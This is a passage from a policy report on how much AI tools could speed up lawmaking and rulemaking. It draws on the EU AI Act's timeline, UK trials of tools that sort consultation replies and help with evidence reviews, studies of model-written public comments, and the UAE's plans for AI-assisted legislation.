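| US: delay before a final rule takes effect | Generally 30 days, or 60 for major rules | An agency can shorten it for good cause |
| EU: time for national parliaments to object that a matter should stay with the member states | 8 weeks | Urgent cases, if the institutions give reasons |
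| EU: gap between a draft's appearance on the Council's agenda and the Council's position | 10 days | Urgent cases, if the institutions give reasons |
| EU: delay between publication and entry into force | 20 days unless the law gives another date | Legislators write in an earlier date |
| EU: time to object to detailed rules that the Commission makes under a law | Set in each law | Parliament and the Council declare early that they will not object |
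| UK: gap between a bill's publication and its first debate | Two weekends, by convention | The government presses ahead sooner |

American agencies often use the exceptions. GAO analysed 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. For 84 of them, agencies cited a statute that let them skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content or set a deadline too tight for comments. Agencies often invited comments afterwards but did not always respond to them.

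Compulsory waits make up only a small part of the time it usually takes to make a law or rule. For a major US rule, a 60-day comment period, two White House reviews of 60 days each and a 60-day delay at the end add up to 240 days, or about eight months of the four years that GAO found. In the EU, the eight weeks and ten days together make up about a tenth of the average 20 months. Most of the time must therefore go to analysis, bargaining, queues and other priorities.

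### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The AI Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. The lengths below are calculated from its dates, most of which come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. The last row ends when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are due to apply.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
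|---|---|---|
| The Council and Parliament each form a position | 21 April 2021 to 14 June 2023 | 784 |
| Trilogues | 14 June to 9 December 2023 | 178 |
| Votes, legal and language checks, signature | 9 December 2023 to 13 June 2024 | 187 |
| Publication and entry into force | 13 June to 1 August 2024 | 49 |
| Transition until high-risk duties apply | 1 August 2024 to 2 December 2027 | 1,218 |
| Total | | 2,416 |

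The EU AI Act took almost 38 months from proposal to signature, nearly twice the EU average. Its high-risk duties take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal, so the transition after signature is longer than the lawmaking.

The Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament took six months longer. Parliament's two lead members published a draft report in April 2022, which drew more than 3,000 amendments, according to a summary on a European Commission website. The political groups then had to decide which amendments they could accept.

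Some of this time also improved the law. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Parliament's position of June 2023 added specific duties for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. If the Act had taken the average 20 months, it would have been signed in December 2022, probably without those duties, and would have needed an amendment almost at once.

The trilogues ended with three days of marathon talks. By then the politicians had settled the substance, but the signature came six months later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) lists the steps. Ambassadors voted on 2 February, two parliamentary committees on 13 February and the full Parliament on 13 March. Lawyers and linguists then checked the text, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The 69 days between the last two votes are the clearest example in the record of a delay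 that better language software might shorten, since the EU publishes its laws in 24 languages.

### Standards that arrived after the law

The EU's AI Act describes high-risk duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write these standards by April 2025. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that by April 2025 the bodies expected to finish in 2026. According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, the Commission then planned to move the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start.

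Language models seem well suited to writing standards, but Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay in the EU AI Act's standards partly to other causes. The standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timetable, and some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work. The committee was also one of the largest and most varied in the history of European standards, and its members had to reach consensus.

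In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided they could skip the formal vote on a draft if national members and stakeholders had responded positively to it. Comments would go into the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS noted criticism that a smaller drafting group and compressed steps would weaken consensus.

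CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards for the EU AI Act, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Those three months included a review by the European Commission, which checks each standard against the Act before giving it legal force, according to its *General FAQ*. The standard took 41 months from request to legal effect.

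Other preparations were late too. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and national governments struggled to appoint enforcers, according to The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May, ten weeks before companies were due to comply.

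By then the EU was already changing the date. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the delay would ensure that standards and guidelines were ready before the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Critics could reply that the delay also gave companies what they had lobbied for.

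### How much of this could AI tools shorten?

The dates of the AI Act give a rough idea of how much of the time it took to make the law could have been shortened. Nobody has measured how much of each stage depended on reading and writing, so the estimate is a range based on one strict and one generous set of assumptions.

The strict version treats the time spent forming positions as mostly bargaining and counts only a tenth of it, or 78 days. It adds the 69 days of legal and language checks after Parliament's vote, for a total of 147 days. It counts none of the time spent on the trilogues or the transition, because negotiators had to agree and companies had to prepare.

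The generous version counts half of the time spent on positions, half of the trilogues, all of the legal and language checks, and half of the transition, for a total of 1,159 days. This assumes that committees and officials spent much of their time waiting for somebody to produce a text, an analysis or a compromise.

| | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Compressible share of 2,416 days | 6% | 48% |
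| Speedup if tools make that part four times faster | 1.05 | 1.56 |
| Time from proposal to high-risk duties, instead of 79 months | 76 months | 51 months |
| Highest possible speedup, with infinitely fast tools | 1.06 | 1.92 |

Under the strict assumptions, AI tools would barely change the finishing date. Under the generous ones, they would bring the high-risk duties forward by more than two years. Keeping up with a doubling in the pace of AI would require a compressible share of at least half, slightly more than even the generous assumptions allow. If claims that AI can make lawmaking 70% faster mean cutting this whole period by 70%, they require a share of at least 70%.

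The result depends much more on the assumption about bargaining than on the choice of end point. When time is measured only to the signature, as in the EU's statistics, the strict share rises to 13% and the generous one stays at 48%. The generous figure is believable if tools can help political groups and governments settle their differences sooner, but the strict one is closer if tools only help each side prepare its arguments.

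### What political priority can do

Without the use of language models, laws under the European Parliament's urgent procedure took 1.7 months on average, compared with 24 months for other EU laws. On 3 May 2023, for example, the Commission proposed a law to speed up ammunition production for Ukraine. Parliament agreed to urgent treatment six days later and set its negotiating position on 1 June. After two trilogues in July, the law was signed on 20 July, 78 days after the proposal.

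The European Investment Fund decision took 37 days, less than the eight weeks that national parliaments normally get, so it could only happen under the exception for urgency. In Britain, a fast-tracked bill still goes through all the normal stages, but faster, as the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* explains. The House of Commons sometimes completes its second and third readings in one day.

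These comparisons exaggerate how much priority can speed up a typical law. Urgent proposals are usually narrow and popular. Parliament approved the investment fund decision by 652 votes to 30 without changing the text. The AI Act could not have passed that way because its supporters disagreed about what it should contain.

The Omnibus on AI is a better test because it was contested. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The Council and Parliament settled their positions in March 2026 and reached a deal on 7 May, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The presidents signed it on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White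 & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the old deadline, and the law cut the usual 20-day delay before taking effect to three days.

The Omnibus took 231 days from proposal to signature, about a fifth of the AI Act's 1,149. It was shorter and amended an existing law, so it should have been quicker. But the Commission's package also included a companion proposal, covering data protection and other digital rules, which had no such deadline. On 1 July 2026 that proposal still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). An automated tracker, BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, still listed it in trilogues on 7 October. The companion proposal affects more laws and interests, which may explain part of the gap, but the same institutions had the same drafting tools for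 both.

The deadline probably explains much of the difference, since without an amendment the high-risk duties would have taken effect before the standards were ready. Even on the generous estimate, AI tools would less than double the speed of lawmaking, whereas the Omnibus moved about five times as fast as the law it amended. For a law that politicians badly want, giving it priority is likely to save more time than faster drafting could.

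But a parliament can prioritize only some bills, because its committee hours and debating days are limited. Moving faster also reduces scrutiny. Between 2020 and 2023 the European Commission made 14 proposals under a treaty article for emergencies that leaves the European Parliament out entirely, compared with five in the previous decade, and Parliament complained. The European Ombudsman later found that the Commission had not properly explained or documented why it skipped normal steps in several other fast-tracked proposals, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*. The Institute for Government's *The legislative process* (2022) advises British ministers to avoid expedited timetables unless they are essential.

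AI tools might help most once a government has decided to move quickly. When a law takes 78 days, with no long waits, two weeks of analysis make up nearly a fifth of the elapsed time, compared with less than 1% of the AI Act's 2,416 days. Tools that let officials check a rushed text against existing law could also reduce the harm done by rushing.

### What the dates leave out

The stages of lawmaking overlap, although timelines such as the one for the AI Act make them look separate. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, a month before Parliament settled its position and more than a year before the Act was signed. It had been engaging with the standards bodies since 2021, according to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Faster votes would not have brought the high-risk duties forward if everyone still had to wait for the standards, so the generous estimate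 may be too high.

Work also continues between meetings. During the 2019 to 2024 term, officials from the EU institutions increasingly held technical meetings between trilogues to make progress on complex laws. Faster analysis shortens a two-month gap if the work takes the full two months, but not if it takes a week and officials spend the rest waiting for the ministers' next free date. Negotiators may also use the time to consult their governments, find allies, or wait for the other side to give in.

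The statistics cover only finished laws and rules. They leave out the time spent on proposals that are still open or were dropped, which makes the process look faster than it is. At the end of the 2019 to 2024 term, the EU had about 120 proposals still open, and the Commission had withdrawn 43. The US Forest Service abandoned three significant rules after working on them for between eight months and almost nine years.

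Official figures for how long lawmaking takes also usually start counting late. EU figures begin with the Commission's proposal, but EU leaders had asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI in October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Much of the evidence gathering and early drafting happens before the proposal, so the figures may leave out some of the stages where AI tools could help most.

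The dates also don't show how many hours people worked on a rule. The agencies GAO reviewed did not track the resources that went into each rule, so a four-year rule may have occupied a large team throughout or gone untouched for three of the four years.

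## Timed trials of AI in policy analysis and consultations

Timed trials measure hours of work, which the dates in a law's history don't show. Researchers and civil servants, mostly in Britain, have recorded how much faster people review studies and sort public responses when they have AI tools. None of these trials measured whether decisions came sooner, so evidence on that has to come from the dates of actual decisions.

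### Two researchers, one question

Before choosing a policy, governments often ask for an evidence review, a summary of the published research. In early 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation that advises governments, asked two junior researchers to each review how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI. The other used the research tools Elicit and Consensus to find papers, and the chatbots Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to screen and summarise them and help with the writing. Both researchers had worked there for about two years and got the same brief and search terms. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reported the hours each researcher logged.

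| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for papers | 23 | 16 | −7 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 | −19 |
| Synthesising the findings | 32.5 | 18.5 | −14 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 | +8.75 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | −27.25 |

Most of the time saved was in analysis and synthesis, which together fell from 66.5 hours to 33.5. Claude summarised a long paper in seconds, and the researcher then checked the summary and asked follow-up questions. Scanning was also faster, even though the AI user spent four of the 16 hours choosing between tools.

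Selection took longer with AI because the researcher working without it had already read many of the papers closely while searching. Revision took longer because the senior staff and civil servants who read both drafts thought the AI-assisted one was weaker. They found it repetitive and stilted, with findings listed one by one instead of built into a connected argument, and one of them compared it to an undergraduate essay. The AI-assisted draft was ready for revision after 63.5 hours, 36% less than the other, but by the end the saving had shrunk to 23%.

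The finished reviews were similar in quality. Each identified six ways in which technology affects growth, and four of the six were much the same. But the two reviews had only four papers in common out of 38. The tools also made mistakes that a reader could easily miss. For example, Claude incorrectly described one study as not covering the UK, because the UK appeared only in a footnote.

One pair of people can't show how much time AI saves in general, because any difference between the two researchers looks like an effect of the tools. The tools saved less than 10 hours if the AI user would have needed only 100 hours without them, but 44.5 hours if that person would have needed 135. The reviewers also knew which draft was AI-assisted, and several said the AI-assisted text made them more suspicious, so they may have asked for more changes to it. Egan and colleagues call the exercise a case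 study and suggest repeating it on many topics, or giving both researchers the same fixed set of papers.

The time saved, less than four working days for one person, was also small compared with the several weeks an official would normally wait for such a review.

### Later tests of research tools

The models in that trial are now old, and such results can become outdated quickly. In 2023, Haman and Školník asked ChatGPT to find papers for a literature review, and two-thirds of those it listed did not exist. They advised researchers not to use it. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which searches the web before it answers, and strongly recommended it.

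Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, recount that reversal, but their own trial was less encouraging. They work on K4DD, a programme that answers research questions from the British foreign ministry, usually within one to two months. Between October 2024 and April 2025, its researchers used three kinds of tool on 19 real requests: a general chatbot, a research assistant that searches academic papers, and software for managing systematic reviews, which aim to cover all the research on a question. The tools showed promise in the early stages of research but were of limited use for complex questions with several parts.

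K4DD tested more requests than the Behavioural Insights Team, and they were real ones, but its researchers did not answer each question both with and without AI. They rated speed and quality themselves on standard forms, so the reported time savings are informed opinions. The trial is still useful because it covers the politically sensitive and thinly researched questions that ministries often ask. A tool that performs well on a topic with thousands of published papers may have little to summarise on a new one.

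K4DD's schedule also shows why faster research may barely change delivery dates. Its products take between one and twenty days of research. If a product needs five days of work and reaches the ministry after a month, a tool that halves the work saves two and a half days.

### How the consultation tools work

Sorting replies to a public consultation suits language models better, because the text already exists and officials mainly need to know which points people made and how often. Without AI, a team reads a sample of the replies, lists the common themes, trains people to use the list, and has them read every reply and mark its themes.

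Consult, the UK government tool from the water review, follows similar steps:

1. Theme generation: software groups similar replies together and proposes a list of themes for each question.
2. Sign-off: the officials running the consultation add, remove and reword themes.
3. Theme mapping: a language model marks each reply with one or more of the approved themes.

Officials then see the totals on a dashboard and can open the original replies. Consult's first live use was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, according to *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a press release from the UK technology ministry (DSIT).

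The Department for Transport developed its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains that several language models read the replies separately, in shuffled order, and another step merges their lists of themes. The tool then assigns a theme to a reply only if most of the models agree. It also looks for points that officials might want to know about even if only a few people made them.

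Sign-off matters because the mapping step can't mark a theme that isn't on the list. When the department compared its tool's themes with lists that people had drawn up themselves, the tool had found 124 of the 165 themes on those lists, or 75%. Half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human lists. Some of these may have been real points that people had missed, and others may have been errors.

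Officials therefore read a random sample of replies before they approve a list. In the department's example, a question has 5,000 replies and 15 themes, each of which appears in at least 5% of the replies. Officials who read 120 replies can be about 95% confident of seeing every theme at least once. But a theme that appears in 1% of replies (50 people) has a 30% chance of being absent from the sample, in which case officials would depend on the tool to find it.

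### Scoring a tool against a person

Evaluators usually measure mapping with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose someone writes that a benefits form is too long, the helpline never answers and the assessor was rude. A human reviewer marks three themes (forms, helpline and assessors), but the tool marks only the first two.

- Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also marked: 2 out of 2, or 1.
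- Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found: 2 out of 3, or 0.67.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.8.

If the tool had also marked travel costs, which the person never mentioned, precision and F1 would both have fallen to 0.67. Evaluators score each reply and then average the scores.

The formula counts the human reviewer's answer as correct, although two careful people often disagree about what a reply means. Evaluators therefore need to compare the score with how well people agree with each other, and that comparison depends heavily on how they collect the human answers.

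### Consult on benefit reform

The largest test of Consult used a 2025 Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI, which built the tool, had 125 people review 87,738 replies to 17 questions. In one phase, two people reviewed each of 17,000 replies, and their agreement, measured by F1 score, was 0.710. In a later phase, one person reviewed each of the other 70,738 replies, and Consult's F1 score against those reviewers was 0.816. The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of cases, while two people gave identical answers in 65%. The Incubator concluded that Consult matched the reviewers more closely than they matched each other.

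But every reviewer, in both phases, saw Consult's answer and then corrected it. The score of 0.816 therefore measures how little reviewers changed Consult's answers. A reviewer who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have given Consult a perfect score.

The design also favours Consult. Its answers differ from a reviewer's only where that reviewer changed them, but two reviewers' answers can differ wherever either of them made a change. If each reviewer independently changed 27% of Consult's answers, both would leave a given answer unchanged only 53% of the time, and they would rarely make exactly the same change to the rest. Consult would therefore agree with each reviewer more often than the reviewers agreed with each other, whether or not it was better at the task.

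Consult's scores varied widely in another part of the evaluation, where it sorted replies that people had sent through a campaign website. When two people reviewed each reply, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below their score of 0.48 against each other. In a later phase, with one reviewer per reply, it scored 0.86 on the same three questions. The Incubator does not explain the increase. Officials may have improved the list of themes between the phases, or the later reviewers may have been more willing to accept what they were shown.

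Other results are more reassuring. Correcting Consult's answers barely changed the order of themes by popularity, and only four of 140 common themes moved by more than two places. Reviewers thought 4.5% of replies made a point missing from the list of themes. Consult did about equally well on replies from disabled and non-disabled people. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult's main fault was probably leaving out themes that applied.

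The median time to check a reply was 19 seconds, and 78% of checks took less than a minute. At 19 seconds each, the roughly 105,000 checks in the two phases would take about 550 hours, though the real total was probably higher because some took much longer. Most of that time went to testing the tool, and a department that trusted it would check far fewer replies.

### When reviewers see the tool's answer first

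People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The Department for Transport acknowledges this risk and tested the tool in two ways. In the blind test, people sorted 9,100 replies to 11 questions without seeing the tool's answers, and the tool scored 0.75. In live use, social researchers corrected the tool's answers on 720 replies to seven questions, and it scored 0.93.

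Anchoring can't explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different replies. Paid online workers wrote most of the replies in the blind test, and other such workers sorted them. The replies in the live test came from a consultation on booking driving tests and a survey of people in Kharkiv, Ukraine.

Pairs of professional researchers sorted 50 replies to each of two questions, which allows a closer comparison. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

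| Question | How people worked | Tool and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for ideas on national transport | Without seeing the tool's answers | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Survey of Kharkiv residents | By correcting the tool's answers | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The pairs of people agreed about equally well on both questions. The tool did clearly worse than a second person on the blind question, and clearly better on the question where people corrected its work. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but 50 replies to each of two different questions can't prove it. On the eight questions that online workers sorted blind, the tool agreed with each worker slightly more than the workers agreed with one another, but the workers didn't agree much, with kappas between 0.34 and 0.54. The claim that the tool matches human experts therefore depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

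A stronger test would give the same replies to two randomly chosen groups of trained reviewers and show the tool's answers to only one group. The difference between the groups' scores would measure anchoring directly.

In the published comparison for the water review, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, according to the technology reporter Greenberg. The figures are not directly comparable, because it is easier to match either of two groups than one particular group. If both percentages cover the same replies, Consult's average agreement with a single group was between 61% and 69%, so its lead over the experts' 55% was 6 to 14 points instead of 28.

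### What the savings estimates rest on

The transport department estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the total cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, one with about 15,000 replies and a million words. It based this estimate on rough figures for survey costs, the experience of researchers who had sorted replies by hand, and estimates of the cost and time of using the tool, rather than on a timed trial.

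The department also reports that analysing replies by hand typically takes more than half of a consultation's budget. By the bottleneck formula, even a free tool that did all this work could save only that share. The lower end of the estimate is therefore plausible, but the upper end is possible only if analysis makes up at least 70% of the cost. Designing the questions, managing the project and writing the report would still cost money. People also have to check the themes, which took users an average of 160 minutes for every 100 replies they read.

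The department also estimates that the tool has already saved 15,000 hours on about 200,000 replies, or four and a half minutes per reply. The replies average about 40 words. Sorting one carefully by hand could take that long, because the reader has to consider a long list of themes. But the saving is that large only if people would otherwise have read every reply, and according to the same evaluation, officials sometimes analyse only a sample when a consultation is very large. In those cases, the tool saves fewer hours but covers more replies than officials would have read.

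Consult's savings need a similar adjustment. An archived government page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, reported early tests in which Consult was 400 times cheaper than existing methods, which cost up to £100,000 per consultation. The water review's £240 computing bill is about 1/400 of £100,000, but it leaves out the experts' 22 hours of checking. The technology ministry values 75,000 days of analysis at £20 million, or £267 a day, so 22 hours cost nearly £800. The total of about £1,000 is still only a hundredth of the cost of the most expensive manual analysis. Most of it pays for the experts' time, so a faster model would not reduce it much.

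### From sorted replies to a decision

The water review is the best case for checking whether faster sorting led to an earlier decision. Its call for evidence opened on 27 February 2025, according to *Independent Commission on the Water Sector Regulatory System* (2025), a page from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Ministers had already said, in a statement on the UK Parliament website announcing the launch, that the final report was due in the summer. It came out in July, so the commission finished on schedule.

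Consult may well have made that possible. At the transport department's rate of four and a half minutes per reply, 50,000 replies would take 3,750 hours, or ten weeks for a team of ten. The commission had less than 13 weeks between the end of the call for evidence and its report, and it also had to write its recommendations in that time. Without the tool, it would probably have had to hire more people, read only a sample or publish later.

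The government claimed on 16 October 2025 that Consult had sped up the decision to abolish Ofwat, according to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025). That was 87 days after the report. Even if the tool saved all ten weeks, that would be only about a seventh of the time between the report and December 2026, when ministers had still not published the bill.

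In the benefits consultation, sorting had even less influence on the main legislation. The government introduced the bill containing its most disputed benefit changes on 18 June 2025, while the consultation was still open, and had not asked the public about those changes. The replies could still shape later reforms. The Department for Work and Pensions also began generating themes before the consultation closed, which shortens the process even without faster software. Teams that sort replies by hand also start before the consultation closes, and Consult allowed the department to start later than usual.

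Faster sorting could also help departments cope with mass machine-written replies, though only if they can tell which ones deserve attention.

### Office assistants and small savings

General office assistants save a few minutes on many small tasks, while consultation tools save many hours on one large task. Estimates of the time office assistants save depend on how it is measured. From the end of September to December 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises documents inside ordinary office software. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

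The figure comes from users' own estimates. Most people don't know how long an email would have taken them without help, and people who enjoy a new tool may overestimate the time it saves. The figure also doesn't show how they used the time they saved.

The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation over roughly the same months, with 1,000 Copilot licences, and watched some staff do set tasks. Copilot users were a little faster at summarising reports and writing emails. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in a spreadsheet. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings made staff more productive.

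Both results can be true, because a civil servant can save several minutes on an email and then lose them on a spreadsheet or spend them on work that nobody was waiting for. The observed tasks are better evidence about speed, though they were short and involved few people. Neither trial tested whether a policy paper reached a minister earlier. Saving 26 minutes a day adds up to a little over two hours a week, which is unlikely to bring a decision forward when the time is scattered across emails and meeting notes.

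### How good is the advice?

AI's speed helps only if its output is useful. In its last test, the Behavioural Insights Team gave ChatGPT a single 350-word brief on technology and growth and asked it to go straight to its conclusions. Egan and colleagues judged the result sensible but "safe", and too general for officials to act on. Larger tests have since found a similar weakness.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal rules proposed between 2016 and 2026. Agencies often change their rules in response to such comments. Among the comments that the study linked to passages an agency added to a final rule, 26% had supplied some of the wording. For 558 sets of proposals, Spangher and colleagues asked language models what should change and compared the models' points with those people had made. Other language models did most of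 the matching, and human checks of samples largely confirmed their work.

Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched a point that a person had made on the same proposal. Most of the rest made a different argument about a topic that people had raised. The models' comments sounded like real ones, but they cited less evidence and addressed almost every provision, while people concentrated on the few that affected them. About 60% of the points from GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's. About 5% of the models' points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's.

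When a model and a person addressed the same point, most models also agreed most often with government bodies or industry and least often with labour unions. GPT-5 mini agreed with government commenters 65% of the time and with unions 48%. Unions' positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, but less so than with the models. Telling a model to write as a union representative did not remove the gap.

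An agency might still use a model to anticipate objections and fix a proposal before publishing it, which could save a round of revision later. In the best case, GPT-5 wrote as seven kinds of commenter, and its comments covered 60% of the points people made. But about 80% of its points matched none of theirs, so officials would have to search a long list for the useful ones. A model could help officials prepare for a public comment period but could not replace one.

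DOCKET does not measure whether a point is right, so it would count a good objection that nobody else thought of as a miss. GPT-5, the most capable model tested, was more than a year old when the paper appeared in November 2026, and newer models may do better. The skew towards government and industry could be harder to fix, because Spangher and colleagues trace it partly to the procedural and economic arguments that models use by default.

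Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models the contents of 15 Romanian law proposals and asked each to write the official memorandum explaining why the change was needed. Another AI model then scored the results against the real memoranda on a scale from 1 to 5. Two versions of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above 4.6, and the three open models, from Meta, scored between 3.75 and 4.

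Those scores probably overstate how well the models did. The AI judge never gave less than 3, and it tended to give longer answers higher marks. Fifteen proposals is also a small sample. A memorandum contains the reasons that sponsors chose to publish, so a model could match it perfectly without helping a legislator decide whether the bill was a good idea.

Models did best on laws that put EU directives into national law, averaging 4.53, because the reasons for these laws follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on bills with a particular local motive, such as one setting aside money for a single religious institution, where the average was 3.93. For such bills, they wrote plausible reasons that had no basis in the actual politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

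A legislator short of time could easily miss such errors because the surrounding text is competent. Checking would take longer on unusual bills, where someone has to find out why the sponsors wanted the law, than on routine ones, where the reasons are easy to confirm. AI advice would therefore save the most time on routine bills, where legislators need it least.

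## Governments that use AI to write laws and rules

The United Arab Emirates has promised to use AI to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Officials at the US Department of Transportation want to turn an idea for a rule into a finished draft in 30 days. Both goals go well beyond the results of the timed trials, which found hours saved on reading and sorting. To compare such deployments, it helps to ask what the tool does, what speed its sponsors promised, what speed gains have been measured and who checks the output.

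| Speed claim | Period it covers | Published result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE laws, up to 70% faster | From research to enactment | None; the government was still developing the system |
| US transport rules, 30 days | From an idea to a draft ready for White House review | None |
| Honolulu building permits, 70% less time | "Completion", with no stated starting point | A think tank's figure, without city data |
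| UAE industrial transactions, five minutes instead of five days | One transaction | A newspaper report |

The two claims about laws and rules describe plans, and no published measurements support them. The other two describe results, but they concern applications under existing rules, where nobody has to agree on a new rule.

### The UAE's 70%

On 14 April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem" and set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the plan starts with a database of all federal and local laws, linked to court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI would track new laws in other countries, look for gaps and contradictions in the UAE's own, and regularly suggest amendments. The government said this would speed up the legislative process by "up to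 70 percent".

The announcement did not say how long laws take now or what "70 percent" meant. If it meant that laws will take 70% less time, one that now takes 12 months would take 3.6. If it meant that the process will run at 1.7 times its present speed, the same law would take about seven months. If the tools made the compressible part of the work four times faster, then by the bottleneck formula 93% of the elapsed time would have to be compressible to achieve the larger cut, and 55% to achieve the smaller one. The words "up to" also weaken the promise, since a single bill passed that quickly would fulfil it.

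AI may well be able to cut a larger share of lawmaking time in the UAE than in the EU, because the UAE is a federation of monarchies whose citizens do not directly elect legislators. But *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, *Schneier on Security*, rejects speed as the main benefit even there. It argues that drafting "is rarely the bottleneck", because amending a law, trading favours and agreeing on its content take much longer, even within a small ruling elite.

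*Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025), by the law firm BSA Law, describes what the system should do at each stage. Before a law exists, the system would compare foreign laws, model the likely effects and write a first draft. While ministries discuss the draft, officials would see everyone's comments in one place, along with the trade-offs between options. After the law takes effect, the system would follow court cases, enforcement and complaints, and recommend changes. The discussion stage matters most for how long the process takes. Ministries might settle their differences sooner if they all worked from the same forecasts, although a ministry could also dispute a forecast it dislikes.

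In January 2026 the UAE government presented a white paper on the system at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Cabinet's General Secretariat wrote it with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, which is also helping to design the system, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The white paper proposes a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's laws and of how courts and officials apply them, which the government could use to simulate proposed changes. One of its principles puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. That order is sensible because courts and companies lose time when a new law contradicts an existing one.

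Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects the rules for businesses to change more often under the new system. Companies would then have to reread the rules and adjust more often, so some of the work of keeping up would move from the government to them.

In November 2026, 19 months after the announcement, the minister in charge, Maryam Al Hammadi, still described the system as under development, according to *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. The government kept the 70% figure, but its aim was now to speed up the "regulatory cycle" by up to that much. That cycle could include enforcement and the assessment of a law's effects, so this may not be the same claim as in 2025.

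The UAE had already updated most of its federal laws without the AI system. According to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the minister said in Davos that the largest legislative reform in the country's history had updated 90% of federal legislation. Those updates would make a good baseline for measuring the system's speed if the government published how long each one took.

Even with a baseline, an average could mislead. Suppose the government makes ten major laws a year and each takes 12 months. If it adds 30 small amendments that AI suggests, and each takes one month, the average falls 69%, from 12 months to 3.75, although each major law still takes 12 months. A fair test would compare similar laws from before and after the government adopted AI, and count from the day officials began work.

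The UAE government says that people will decide at every critical point, but one of its own targets will make this harder. In April 2026 the Cabinet announced that it wanted to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that act with little supervision, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. How much control people have in practice will depend on how many AI proposals each reviewer has to check.

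### Thirty days for a US transport rule

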